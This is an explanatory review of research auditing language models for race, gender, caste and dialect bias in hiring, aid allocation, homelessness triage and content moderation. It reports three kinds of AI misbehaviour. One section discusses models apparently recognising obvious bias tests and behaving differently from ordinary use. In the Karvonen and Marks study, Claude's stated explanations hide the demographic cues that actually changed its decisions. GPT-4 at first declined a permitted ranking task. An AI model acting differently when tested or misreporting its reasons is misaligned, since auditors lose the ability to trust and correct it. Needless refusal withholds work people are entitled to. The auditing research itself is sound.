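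The "before" in this before-and-after comparison is a single model, GPT-3.5, and other researchers who audited it got different results. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications from a large Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. These included résumés and transcripts of recorded interview answers from 801 applicants for teaching jobs. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, changing names, pronouns, titles and other clues. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. Eight models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then rated every version from 1 to 5.

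The models rated women higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates higher than White ones. The differences were small, mostly within about 0.2 of a standard deviation. To test whether GPT-3.5 was responding to the district's racially diverse schools, Gaebler and colleagues replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia. The pattern persisted, as it did when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines.

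For the third and largest audit, *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs by randomly combining real work histories, education and skills, then gave each a random name. They relied on the size of the sample to even out differences between résumés, whereas Gao and colleagues compared matched copies. Five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored the résumés from 0 to 100. According to the researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than White men.

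For GPT-3.5, the three audits compare like this:

| Audit | What the model gave | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | Favoured men | Favoured White names |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Favoured women | Favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Favoured women | Black men below White men, Black women above White women |

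The audits differed in their applications, their prompts and perhaps the exact version of the model, since OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times under the same name. A different version can't be the whole explanation, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) cites two earlier résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither. The newer models' lack of bias towards White names looks fairly secure, at least for this kind of task, because it appeared in models from eight companies, but the claim that they reversed an earlier bias is much weaker.

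Averaging results for men and women can hide racial gaps. In An and colleagues' 2024 preprint, which covered only GPT-3.5, Black men scored 0.30 points below White men, while Black women scored about 0.16 points above White women. An audit of race alone would have found a Black disadvantage of just 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. Gao and colleagues published one racial gap per model, with men and women combined, so a newer model that favours Black names overall could still disadvantage Black men.

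GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points out of 100 could mean that about 6 résumés in 100 lost five points each, and some of those would fall below a pass mark. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than comparable White men. Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than White men, and White women were 1.4 points more likely.

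The preference for women is the most consistent finding across these studies. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and their colleagues (2024) also found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. Racial bias seems to depend heavily on the type of software. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) tested models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description, rather than answering questions. These models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. An employer therefore can't assume that a favourable audit of a chatbot also covers the search tool that selects résumés for it.

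### Choosing between two candidates

In all but the last of those audits, the models judged one candidate at a time. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) instead gave each of 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. Ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions produced about 30,700 usable decisions.

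The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favored women. Because each pair of CVs appeared twice with the names reversed, a model that judged only the CVs would have chosen each gender exactly half the time. An average of 56.9% means that in at least 13.8% of pairs, the model picked the woman both times, whichever CV had her name on it. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for which gender, the preference disappeared.

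The preference also almost vanished when the models scored the same CVs one at a time. Women's scores were very slightly higher overall, but no individual model showed a clear difference. A faint preference can probably decide a forced choice between two similar CVs, while scoring allows a tie. Rozado used language models to generate closely matched CVs, so his result applies more to choosing between finalists than to sorting a mixed pile of applications.

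The order of the CVs mattered more than the gender of the names. The models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. Roy and colleagues found the opposite tendency in four newer models, which were better at identifying the stronger résumé when it came second. Either effect can decide which candidate gets the job.

### What a name-swap audit cannot show

A model can pass a name-swap audit and still be useless at hiring. If it rejected everyone, its callback gap and flip rate would both be zero. If it tossed a coin for each résumé, it would also have no callback gap on average, although a flip rate of about 50% would reveal the randomness. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, therefore recommends testing both whether a hiring tool is biased and whether it can recognise competent candidates. Auditors can partly test competence in the same experiment by varying résumé quality, as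 Bertrand and Mullainathan did, and checking that stronger résumés do better under every name.

Comparing two names also misses effects that both names share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that one Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, while a Claude model scored two stronger résumés higher with any of the three. If every name moves the score by a similar amount, the gap between groups stays near zero. An employer that mixed named and anonymous applications could then treat people unequally even though its model had passed the audit.

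The bigger limitation is that real applicants differ in more than their names. Suppose a model marks down anyone with a two-year break in employment. In a name-swap audit, the man's and the woman's résumés show the same work history, so the model treats them alike and passes. Among real applicants, more women than men may have taken time off to raise children, and the model would then reject more women. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the break predicts how well someone would do the job, which a name-swap audit doesn't test.

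The pymetrics software scored applicants on games, so changing their names would presumably not have changed their scores. Yet it failed the four-fifths test for Black applicants at 82 positions. A name-swap audit wouldn't have found those gaps. Comparing recommendation rates reveals them but can't show what caused them, so an employer needs both methods.

The common proposal to remove names from applications before a model sees them has the same problem. A model that never sees a name will pass any name-swap audit, but Gaebler and colleagues found that hiding names, pronouns and other obvious clues made little difference to how often the real applicants in their study from each group got high ratings. Models could still infer many applicants' race and gender from what remained. For instance, past jobs can indicate gender, and dialect can indicate race.

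Even a perfect audit of the first screening covers only that step. Callbacks aren't job offers, and Kline and colleagues note that bias may appear only later in the process or among candidates whose qualifications the audit didn't include. Distinctive names also represent only some members of a group. Many Black Americans have names that a recruiter or a model wouldn't associate with any race. Either may infer their race from something else in the file, or not at all.

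## How the design of an audit changes its result

Auditors of GPT-3.5 disagreed about which groups it favoured, although each team compared applications of similar quality. The size of a measured bias, and sometimes its direction, can depend on what auditors ask the model, whether they show it one applicant or several, how much they say about the job, and how they signal race or gender. Random variation in a model's answers can also look like bias.

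### Rating, ranking and dividing money

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The appeals resembled those on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, and the study varied the writer's name and the cause of the hardship. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among the people in a group.

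When the models rated appeals one at a time, they scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When they ranked appeals side by side, they put Asian claimants 0.067 places behind White claimants and showed no clear difference between Black and White claimants. An auditor who used only ratings would have reported that the models favoured minorities, while one who used only rankings would have reported a penalty for Asian claimants. Both effects are tiny, and a gap of 0.067 places is equivalent to dropping one place in about one list out of 15.

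The cause of the hardship mattered far more than the name. When dividing the money, the models gave an average of $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had caused it themselves, for example by quitting a job.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs outside charity appeals, in hiring, consumer lending and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care). For each field, they used 12 fictitious profiles published with *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) and put 40 different names on each profile. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. Including follow-up tests, the study used 40,726 requests.

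Before collecting data, Vohra and Ravikiran chose one main test, whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed direction between rating and ranking. The gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats (95% confidence interval −0.15 to +0.17). They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering four group contrasts in each field and format. None showed a clear difference after they corrected for the number of tests.

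### What a null result can rule out

An audit may find no bias either because there is none or because the test is too weak to detect it. To tell which was the case, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The sizes below are in standard deviations.

| Disparity planted | Disparity recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
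| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method clearly detected the two larger disparities but couldn't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The effects Lukk reported are about as small as those two.

The researchers also calculated the smallest gap that each test had an 80% chance of detecting. For rankings, this was 0.25 places in hiring, 0.13 in lending and 0.23 in triage, all well above the penalty of 0.067 places that Lukk found. They therefore ran 600 more sets of hiring rankings on each model. The combined estimate was a gap of 0.008 places in favour of Black applicants, and the data ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052. The researchers disclose that they added these rankings after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, a penalty of the size Lukk found could still exist.

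The ratings are less reassuring, because Black job applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half of Lukk's figure. The gap was in the same direction for four of the five models. It was not statistically significant after correction for 36 tests, but a small advantage for Black applicants in ratings remains plausible.

The two studies also differed in their ranking rules, which could explain the missing reversal. Vohra and Ravikiran let the models give equal ranks, whereas Lukk asked for an order of priority. A model with a very weak preference might reveal it only when ties aren't allowed. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's own appeals on their five models, both effects pointed the same way as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. It is therefore unclear whether the reversal came from the charity appeals, the forced ordering or chance.

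An audit that records only yes-or-no decisions can also miss small effects. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé, some of the models they tested usually still gave the same decision, so a name with only a slight effect on those models would rarely change the decision.

### Who comes first and who gets the better résumé

The first applicant on the list gained 0.11 places on average in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too imprecise to show that position matters more than race or gender, but an auditor who always listed the White name first could easily mistake an effect of position for an effect of race.

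An auditor can't fix this by assuming that first place is always an advantage, because it tended to be a disadvantage in the models that Roy and colleagues tested. The safe approach is to put every group in every position equally often, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

The researchers were less careful when they tested whether the wording of the instructions mattered. They reran some of the hiring ratings with reworded instructions, but their schedule put Black names on weaker applications more often, which made a trivial change in wording appear to cause a large bias. Under one version, Black applicants averaged 3.01 out of 5 and White applicants 3.43, but the same applications had scored 2.96 and 3.39 under the original instructions. When the researchers distributed the names evenly, the averages were 3.23 for Black applicants and 3.17 for White applicants. The main experiment didn't have this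 problem, because every name appeared on every application.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

An audit that gives a model four identical résumés under different names doesn't look like ordinary work. In Lukk's study, when the appeals for money differed only in a name signalling race or gender, the typical model split the money equally every time. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each person in a group a different appeal, and rotated the appeals so that every racial group had each one equally often. Equal splits fell to 2% of the groups that varied race, and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Four people shared $10,000, so the $121 gap was about 5% of an equal share.

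Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious version as a bias test, or reacted to its resemblance to tests in their training data. Equal treatment may also be the right answer when the appeals are the same. When the appeals differed in the cause of the hardship instead of the name, the models split the money equally only 3% of the time. Lukk takes this as a sign that they behave differently when race or gender is involved. But the cause of a hardship can affect how deserving someone seems, and a name shouldn't, so the contrast doesn't show that the models recognised a test.

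As a comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models four copies of an application that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models rated these as tied every time, just as they did when the copies differed only in a name suggesting the applicant's race. The ties therefore don't show any special caution about race.

The researchers also showed each model its own earlier request and asked what the request had been for. The table gives the share of cases in which the models called it a test of fairness or bias.

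| What the model had seen | Multiple-choice question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| One application under four racial names | 100% | 89% |
| One application with four hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Four different applications, with race varied | 70% | 2% |
| Four different applications, with no racial contrast | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

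The multiple-choice question seems to have suggested the answer, since models chose "fairness test" for 74% of lists with no racial contrast. The open question is probably a better guide, though a model could suspect a test without mentioning it.

A side-by-side audit of identical applications reveals little about how a model ranks real applicants, who are never identical. A large gap in such an audit would still be evidence of bias, because the model would have shown it even in an obvious test. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence that the model is unbiased. The audits by Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they showed models one application at a time.

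### Noise that looks like bias

A model that scores the same résumé twice may give it 70 and then 74. An auditor needs to know how large such differences are before attributing a similar difference to the name on the résumé. Morla and colleagues found that they had made a mistake in this comparison that other auditors could also make.

Their benchmark scores each profile under six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two runs of the same application. The first gap was about 2.4 times the second, which they read as substantial bias.

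Dice show what went wrong. If you roll two dice, the average difference between them is 1.94. If you roll six, the average gap between the highest and lowest is 4.12, because more dice give more chances of an extreme number. For scores that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gaps are:

two scores: 1.128σ

six scores: 2.534σ

ratio = 2.534 / 1.128 = 2.25

A model with no bias would therefore produce a ratio of about 2.25, so the method itself produced almost all of the draft's 2.4.

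Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of approving each application on each run. Two runs will disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), while six runs will include at least one disagreement in 47% (1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶), or 2.6 times as many. A flip rate based on pairs, like the one calculated from Gao and colleagues' data, avoids this inflation but can still include some randomness. Even with a model set to give its most probable answer, Morla and colleagues got two different decisions from three identical requests.

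To correct for this, they ran every application two or three times, measured how much the answers varied, and calculated how far apart six scores would be from that variation alone. They then compared the actual spread of the six scores with that figure. They also ran a shuffling test, in which they randomly reassigned the six scores within each profile to the six groups, recalculated the group averages, and repeated this 10,000 times. If shuffled data rarely produce a gap between group averages as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

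The final study covered 7,909 decisions by three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. It also varied the prompt, for instance by asking the model to reason step by step or to imagine a discussion between an advocate and a sceptic. Of the 34 combinations of model, field and prompt, four passed the shuffling test, all in hiring. In each of the four, White men's names had the lowest average, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. In another combination, which narrowly missed the cutoff, Black men's names had the lowest average, by a wider margin.

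With one prompt, Sonnet advanced White men 50% of the time and Black women 65%, which fails the four-fifths test. But each group had only 48 decisions, so the gap is seven approvals (24 against 31). To measure moderate effects reliably, the researchers recommend at least 36 profiles with three runs each, compared with the 24 profiles and two runs they used in hiring.

The benchmark also measures whether a model requests more information about some groups than others, which most audits miss. A request for another document can delay an applicant even if the model later approves her. In one version of the test, the model could request one more item before deciding. It never received the item, so the test couldn't measure how the answer would affect the decision. In hiring, Haiku made such requests for 17% of Black women, 13% of Black men, 10% of White men and 8% of each other group. With 60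 decisions per group, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is five requests, and the shuffling test showed no significant difference (p = 0.78). An earlier version had reported a near-significant result, but a programming error had discarded two thirds of the data.

The profiles are fictitious, and three of the four models come from one company. A clinician who reviewed the triage test objected that triage sets priorities rather than rejecting patients, so a yes-or-no decision is the wrong measure. Morla and colleagues describe the benchmark as a screening tool and warn against citing a good result as clearance to use a model.

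Noise may also explain some of Lukk's $121 gap. Lukk measured the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favoured, so random differences between models add up instead of cancelling out. Disguised groups contain different appeals, which probably adds random variation in how the models divide the money. A comparison using names from a single racial group would show how much of the increase comes from noise.

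### Details about the employer and the job

Many developers and employers try to prevent bias by telling the model to ignore race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that this worked in simple tests but often failed in more realistic ones. They tried four such instructions, ranging from a brief legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. When the test contained only a résumé and a basic prompt, the race and gender gaps nearly disappeared.

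The researchers then added the employer's name, the location and a description of company culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, three leading models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) selected Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumés. For the smaller Mistral model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Every bias that emerged favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

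Asking the leading models to explain their reasoning before deciding made the racial gap disappear, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer could therefore pass an audit and then end up with a biased tool by tightening its hiring standard, without changing the model.

The explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signalled race or gender changed, but it never gave either as a reason. A recruiter who read the explanations would have seen only ordinary comments about qualifications.

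Karvonen and Marks got better results by altering the models internally. They found the patterns of activity that differed between racial groups or genders and held them at the midpoint, which kept every gap below 2.5 points. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't do this because it lacks access to the model's inner workings. Their tests also left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screening tool would normally have.

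The wording of job advertisements can have a similar effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate, from 1 to 10, how well jobs suited otherwise identical candidates. For advertisements with words such as "competitive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85. For advertisements with words such as "collaborative", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. An audit that used only one kind of advertisement could therefore find women rated slightly below men or clearly above them, depending on which kind it used.

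The researchers also compared advertisements that welcomed diverse candidates with ones that stressed "cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Advertisement | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 |
| Cultural fit | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the cultural-fit wording as a penalty on non-White candidates, because those candidates' scores fell furthest. But White candidates still had the lowest average with both wordings. The cultural-fit wording mostly removed an advantage that the other groups had with inclusive advertisements. The profiles stated each candidate's race, which real résumés rarely do, so these gaps may be larger than an employer would see.

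### Signals other than names

A model might infer someone's race from details other than a name. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, racial gaps remained when résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of demographic signal across three models and 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through the user's name, African American dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one signal suggested that Black users got more favourable answers while another suggested the opposite. An auditor relying on one signal would have disagreed with the majority result about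 the direction of racial bias in about a third of cases, though the majority result isn't necessarily right.

The models also differed in how readily they connected a signal with race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99% of plain statements but for only 9% to 36% of Black-associated names, depending on the list of names. The rater models that Morla and colleagues used identified the intended race of every name when asked about the names alone. A model may be able to identify the race a name usually signals but not infer race from it while answering a question about something else. If so, a name-swap audit could miss a bias that appears when race is more obvious.

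OLMo 2, a small model, never predicted that a user writing in African American dialect was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. The dialect versions also used simpler sentences, which may have caused the difference. If so, a job applicant who writes that way would still be affected, and hiding her race from the model wouldn't help her.

These studies all concern American racial groups. Roy and colleagues tested for caste bias in India by putting 80 names on each of their résumés. Some surnames were associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects because of historical disadvantage, and others were not. They found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting overall.

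Individual scores could still differ sharply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave an orthopaedic surgeon 30 out of 100 as Rahul Damor, whose surname is from the protected group, and 70 as Rahul Tiwari. Nemotron-3-Ultra did the opposite with a senior lawyer, giving her 78 as Sneha Yadav, whose surname the researchers also classed as protected, and 55 as Sneha Jha. These examples aren't evidence of caste bias, because the researchers picked them after seeing the results, and any large set of scores will contain some extreme pairs. But with a pass mark of 60, the surgeon would get an interview only as Rahul Tiwari.

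## Evidence from benefits, moderation and policing

Most audits of language models as decision-makers concern hiring. Benefits offices, online platforms and police forces also make important decisions about people, and their mistakes cause different harms. An engineer wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but a family wrongly denied benefits usually has no other office to try. Someone wrongly stopped by the police didn't ask for a decision at all, and the stop can't be undone.

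| Area | Wrong decision against the person | Wrong decision in the person's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | She misses one job but can apply for others | The employer interviews or hires someone unsuitable |
| Benefits | She goes without money or housing | Public money or a scarce place goes to the wrong household |
| Moderation | She loses a post, or her account and its audience | The people whom the post attacks have to see it |
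| Policing | Officers question, search or arrest her | A crime continues and its victim gets no help |

A rule against unreviewed adverse decisions is easier to defend in hiring than in moderation, because an employer that gives doubtful applicants a chance bears most of the consequences itself. Under the same rule, a platform could leave doubtful posts, including threats, online while they wait for a reviewer, and the harm would fall on the people those posts attack.

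### Benefits

A benefits office could use a language model to check claims against eligibility rules, flag possible fraud, or decide who comes first when there isn't enough for everyone. Homeless services also have to decide who comes first. In St. Louis, a household may get a place in an emergency shelter or one of a smaller number of places in longer-term housing with support. Households that don't get the longer-term housing typically stay in the shelter.

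In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could rank these households. They used questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, collected between 2021 and 2024. St. Louis has scored such answers with the VI-SPDAT and with a shorter questionnaire, the Risk/Medical Frailty Score (RMFS). The VI-SPDAT, which more than a thousand North American communities have adopted, adds up points for housing history, health and social support.

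The researchers showed a model two households' answers and asked which should get the longer-term housing. They did this for about 40% of all possible pairs, which came to roughly 21,000 comparisons for the single adults alone. They then combined the results into a ranking, using a method that gives a household more credit for beating others that win most of their comparisons. They repeated the process to see whether the same model would produce the same ranking.

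They measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. If *d* is the difference between a household's positions in two rankings of *n* households without ties, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The table gives the agreement between each model's two runs, followed by the agreement of each run with the VI-SPDAT.

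| Group | Llama, run to run | DeepSeek, run to run | Llama and VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

A young person near the top of DeepSeek's first ranking could be almost anywhere in its second. Some of this instability may come from the method, because each run apparently drew its own sample of pairs. Agreement with the RMFS was also weak, between −0.03 and 0.16.

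Llama's negative figures may reflect different priorities rather than a misreading of the questionnaires. The prompt mentioned household need but didn't say that the most vulnerable should come first, which is the principle behind the official scores, so a model might favour the households most likely to do well. Pokharel and colleagues found signs of this in a separate test of eight mostly larger models, including GPT-4, on ten pairs of households. Given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight tended to choose the household at lower risk. An office that uses a model for this work would at least have to state its priorities in the instructions.

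GPT-4 at first declined to choose, on the grounds that it wasn't qualified. The researchers repeated the request until it answered. A busy caseworker could do the same, so a refusal offers little protection if repeating the request gets an answer.

The researchers also checked which rankings best predicted who received intensive housing help. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen household that got help ranks above a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT scored 0.69, the RMFS 0.60, Llama 0.62 in both runs, and DeepSeek 0.51 to 0.52. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

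Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than the official scores did. The VI-SPDAT did predict them better for single adults, but Llama did about as well as the RMFS. Caseworkers are also supposed to consult the official scores, which gives those scores an advantage in this comparison. The caseworkers' decisions depended partly on what housing was free at the time, so they cannot be treated as the correct answers.

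The bigger limitation is that the ranking test used two small models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, that are now well out of date. The researchers ran them on their own machines to keep the records confidential. The results are a good reason to test any model for consistency before using it on claimants, but they are weak evidence of how a current model would rank the same households.

A model that doesn't decide claims can also keep people from getting benefits. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified for government benefits, although gender didn't affect eligibility. A woman who believes the answer may never apply, so the benefits office would have no record of the mistake.

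Evidence from a live welfare system has to come from models other than language models. Amsterdam's Smart Check was a conventional machine-learning model that picked out welfare applications for further investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, it used 15 data points and learned from historical records, and an employee then checked the applications. After earlier Dutch systems had harmed innocent people, the city wanted to protect vulnerable applicants rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible, according to a summary of the newspaper Trouw's reporting by the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit.

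Tests before the launch revealed bias, so the city revised the model. But the Pulitzer Center reports that some bias, including against women, remained in the live pilot, and that the city abandoned the system. The employee's check couldn't undo this bias, because the flag was already an adverse decision.

Amsterdam at least checked its welfare fraud model for bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

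Benefits also differ from hiring in that errors should be easier to find. Published rules usually determine whether a claimant is entitled to a payment, so a reviewer can often establish the right answer from documents, whereas nobody can look up which of two engineers would have been better at the job. This advantage disappears when an office rations something scarce, as in St. Louis, because the order of priority is then a political choice.

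### Moderation

A moderation model assesses whether a post breaks the platform's rules, and the platform may then remove the post or suspend the account. Many platforms have relied on Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. Google is now retiring it, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy.

Having people review every post is impractical because there are so many. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) compared commercial moderation services, of which OpenAI's accepted up to 25 posts a second, or 2.16 million a day. At 30 seconds per post, reviewing that many would take 18,000 hours of work a day, or 2,250 people on eight-hour shifts. Even at $1.80 an hour, the lowest moderator's wage the paper mentions, this would cost $32,400 a day, while Amazon's service would charge $432 for the same number of 200-character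 posts. Human reviewers also have to look at distressing material all day, which can damage their mental health. If a platform escalated only 5% of the posts to people, it would need about 113 reviewers.

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, including Perspective. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as signs of hate speech. They flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as posts arguing against hatred. They also missed hateful posts that avoided slurs and obvious group names, particularly when the target was LGBTQIA+ people, so the same group can have legitimate posts removed and still receive abuse. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. Amazon's used BERT, which is older and smaller than a large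 language model.

#### Dialect

People usually write résumés in formal English and posts in their everyday language, so a model's reaction to dialect matters more in moderation than in hiring. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, on pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and the other in African American English, which has its own consistent grammar.

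Each model answered yes-or-no questions about the texts. On average, models called the African American English messages toxic 9 percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often. Of the 19 models, 18 showed the toxicity gap and all showed the anger gap, though the anger gap was statistically significant for only nine. Törnberg used 20 pairs of messages and created the dialect versions by systematically applying known features, so the gap on real posts could be quite different in size. A toxicity rating also leads to removal only if it crosses the platform's cutoff.

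Törnberg also asked the models whether they would hire the people described. A Black name raised the share of yes answers by 3 percentage points. A short introduction written in African American English lowered it by 31 points, which an audit that only swapped names would have missed.

The bias may also depend on how the texts are presented. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when models rated the same message in both dialects at once than when they rated single tweets. Platforms normally judge posts one at a time, so this finding is more worrying for rankings.

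#### Slurs and their speakers

Some groups now use slurs once aimed at them among themselves, with affection or pride. A moderator who sees only the word can easily mistake this for abuse. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts containing the n-word, the b-word or an anti-gay slur. Four systems were built for moderation, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and Meta's LlamaGuard 3, and four were general models, including GPT-4o. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post.

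Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community's majority using Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that always gave that answer would be right 59% of the time. Chance agreement would also be 59%, so its κ would be 0. The real systems had κ values between −0.10 and 0.30 across all the posts. For the n-word, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation system from the research institute AI2, flagged every reclaimed use of every slur. That comparison is a little unfair because WildGuard was designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

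Adding definitions to the prompt helped some systems and made others worse. Chance and Chang added a statement to the prompt for ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, saying that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for abusive ones. Its judgments matched the community's more often mainly because it had become more lenient, which would let more abuse through.

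The community judges were asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group. A platform often doesn't know whether the writer does, and neither would a human reviewer who sees only the post. Escalation would help only if the reviewer could also see the conversation or the writer's other posts. The general models in this test are old, so newer ones may do better.

#### A current model on three Arabic dialects

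The best recent evidence on error rates comes from *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Terra on YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of its dialect had judged whether each comment was sexist. The researchers compared the model with smaller Arabic models they had trained on about 1,500 comments per dialect.

The overall scores were close, but the models made opposite kinds of mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 on macro-F1, and the best conventionally trained small model scored 0.77. Macro-F1 averages performance on sexist and non-sexist comments and has a maximum of 1. Depending on the prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 18% to 23% of the comments that all three speakers considered acceptable, compared with 12% to 14% for the small models. It caught 93% of the comments that all three considered sexist, compared with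 78% to 80% for the small models.

Many of the texts that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist were religious advice about modesty, such as telling women that the hijab is an obligation, or ordinary arguments about marriage and money. These mistakes would mostly affect religious users, even though the model used the same definition of sexism as the human judges.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 comments are sexist. If the model catches 93% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, it will flag 465 comments correctly and 1,900 wrongly. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the researchers chose videos on contentious subjects and deliberately included more comments that looked sexist. But when most posts are acceptable, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce more wrong removals than right ones.

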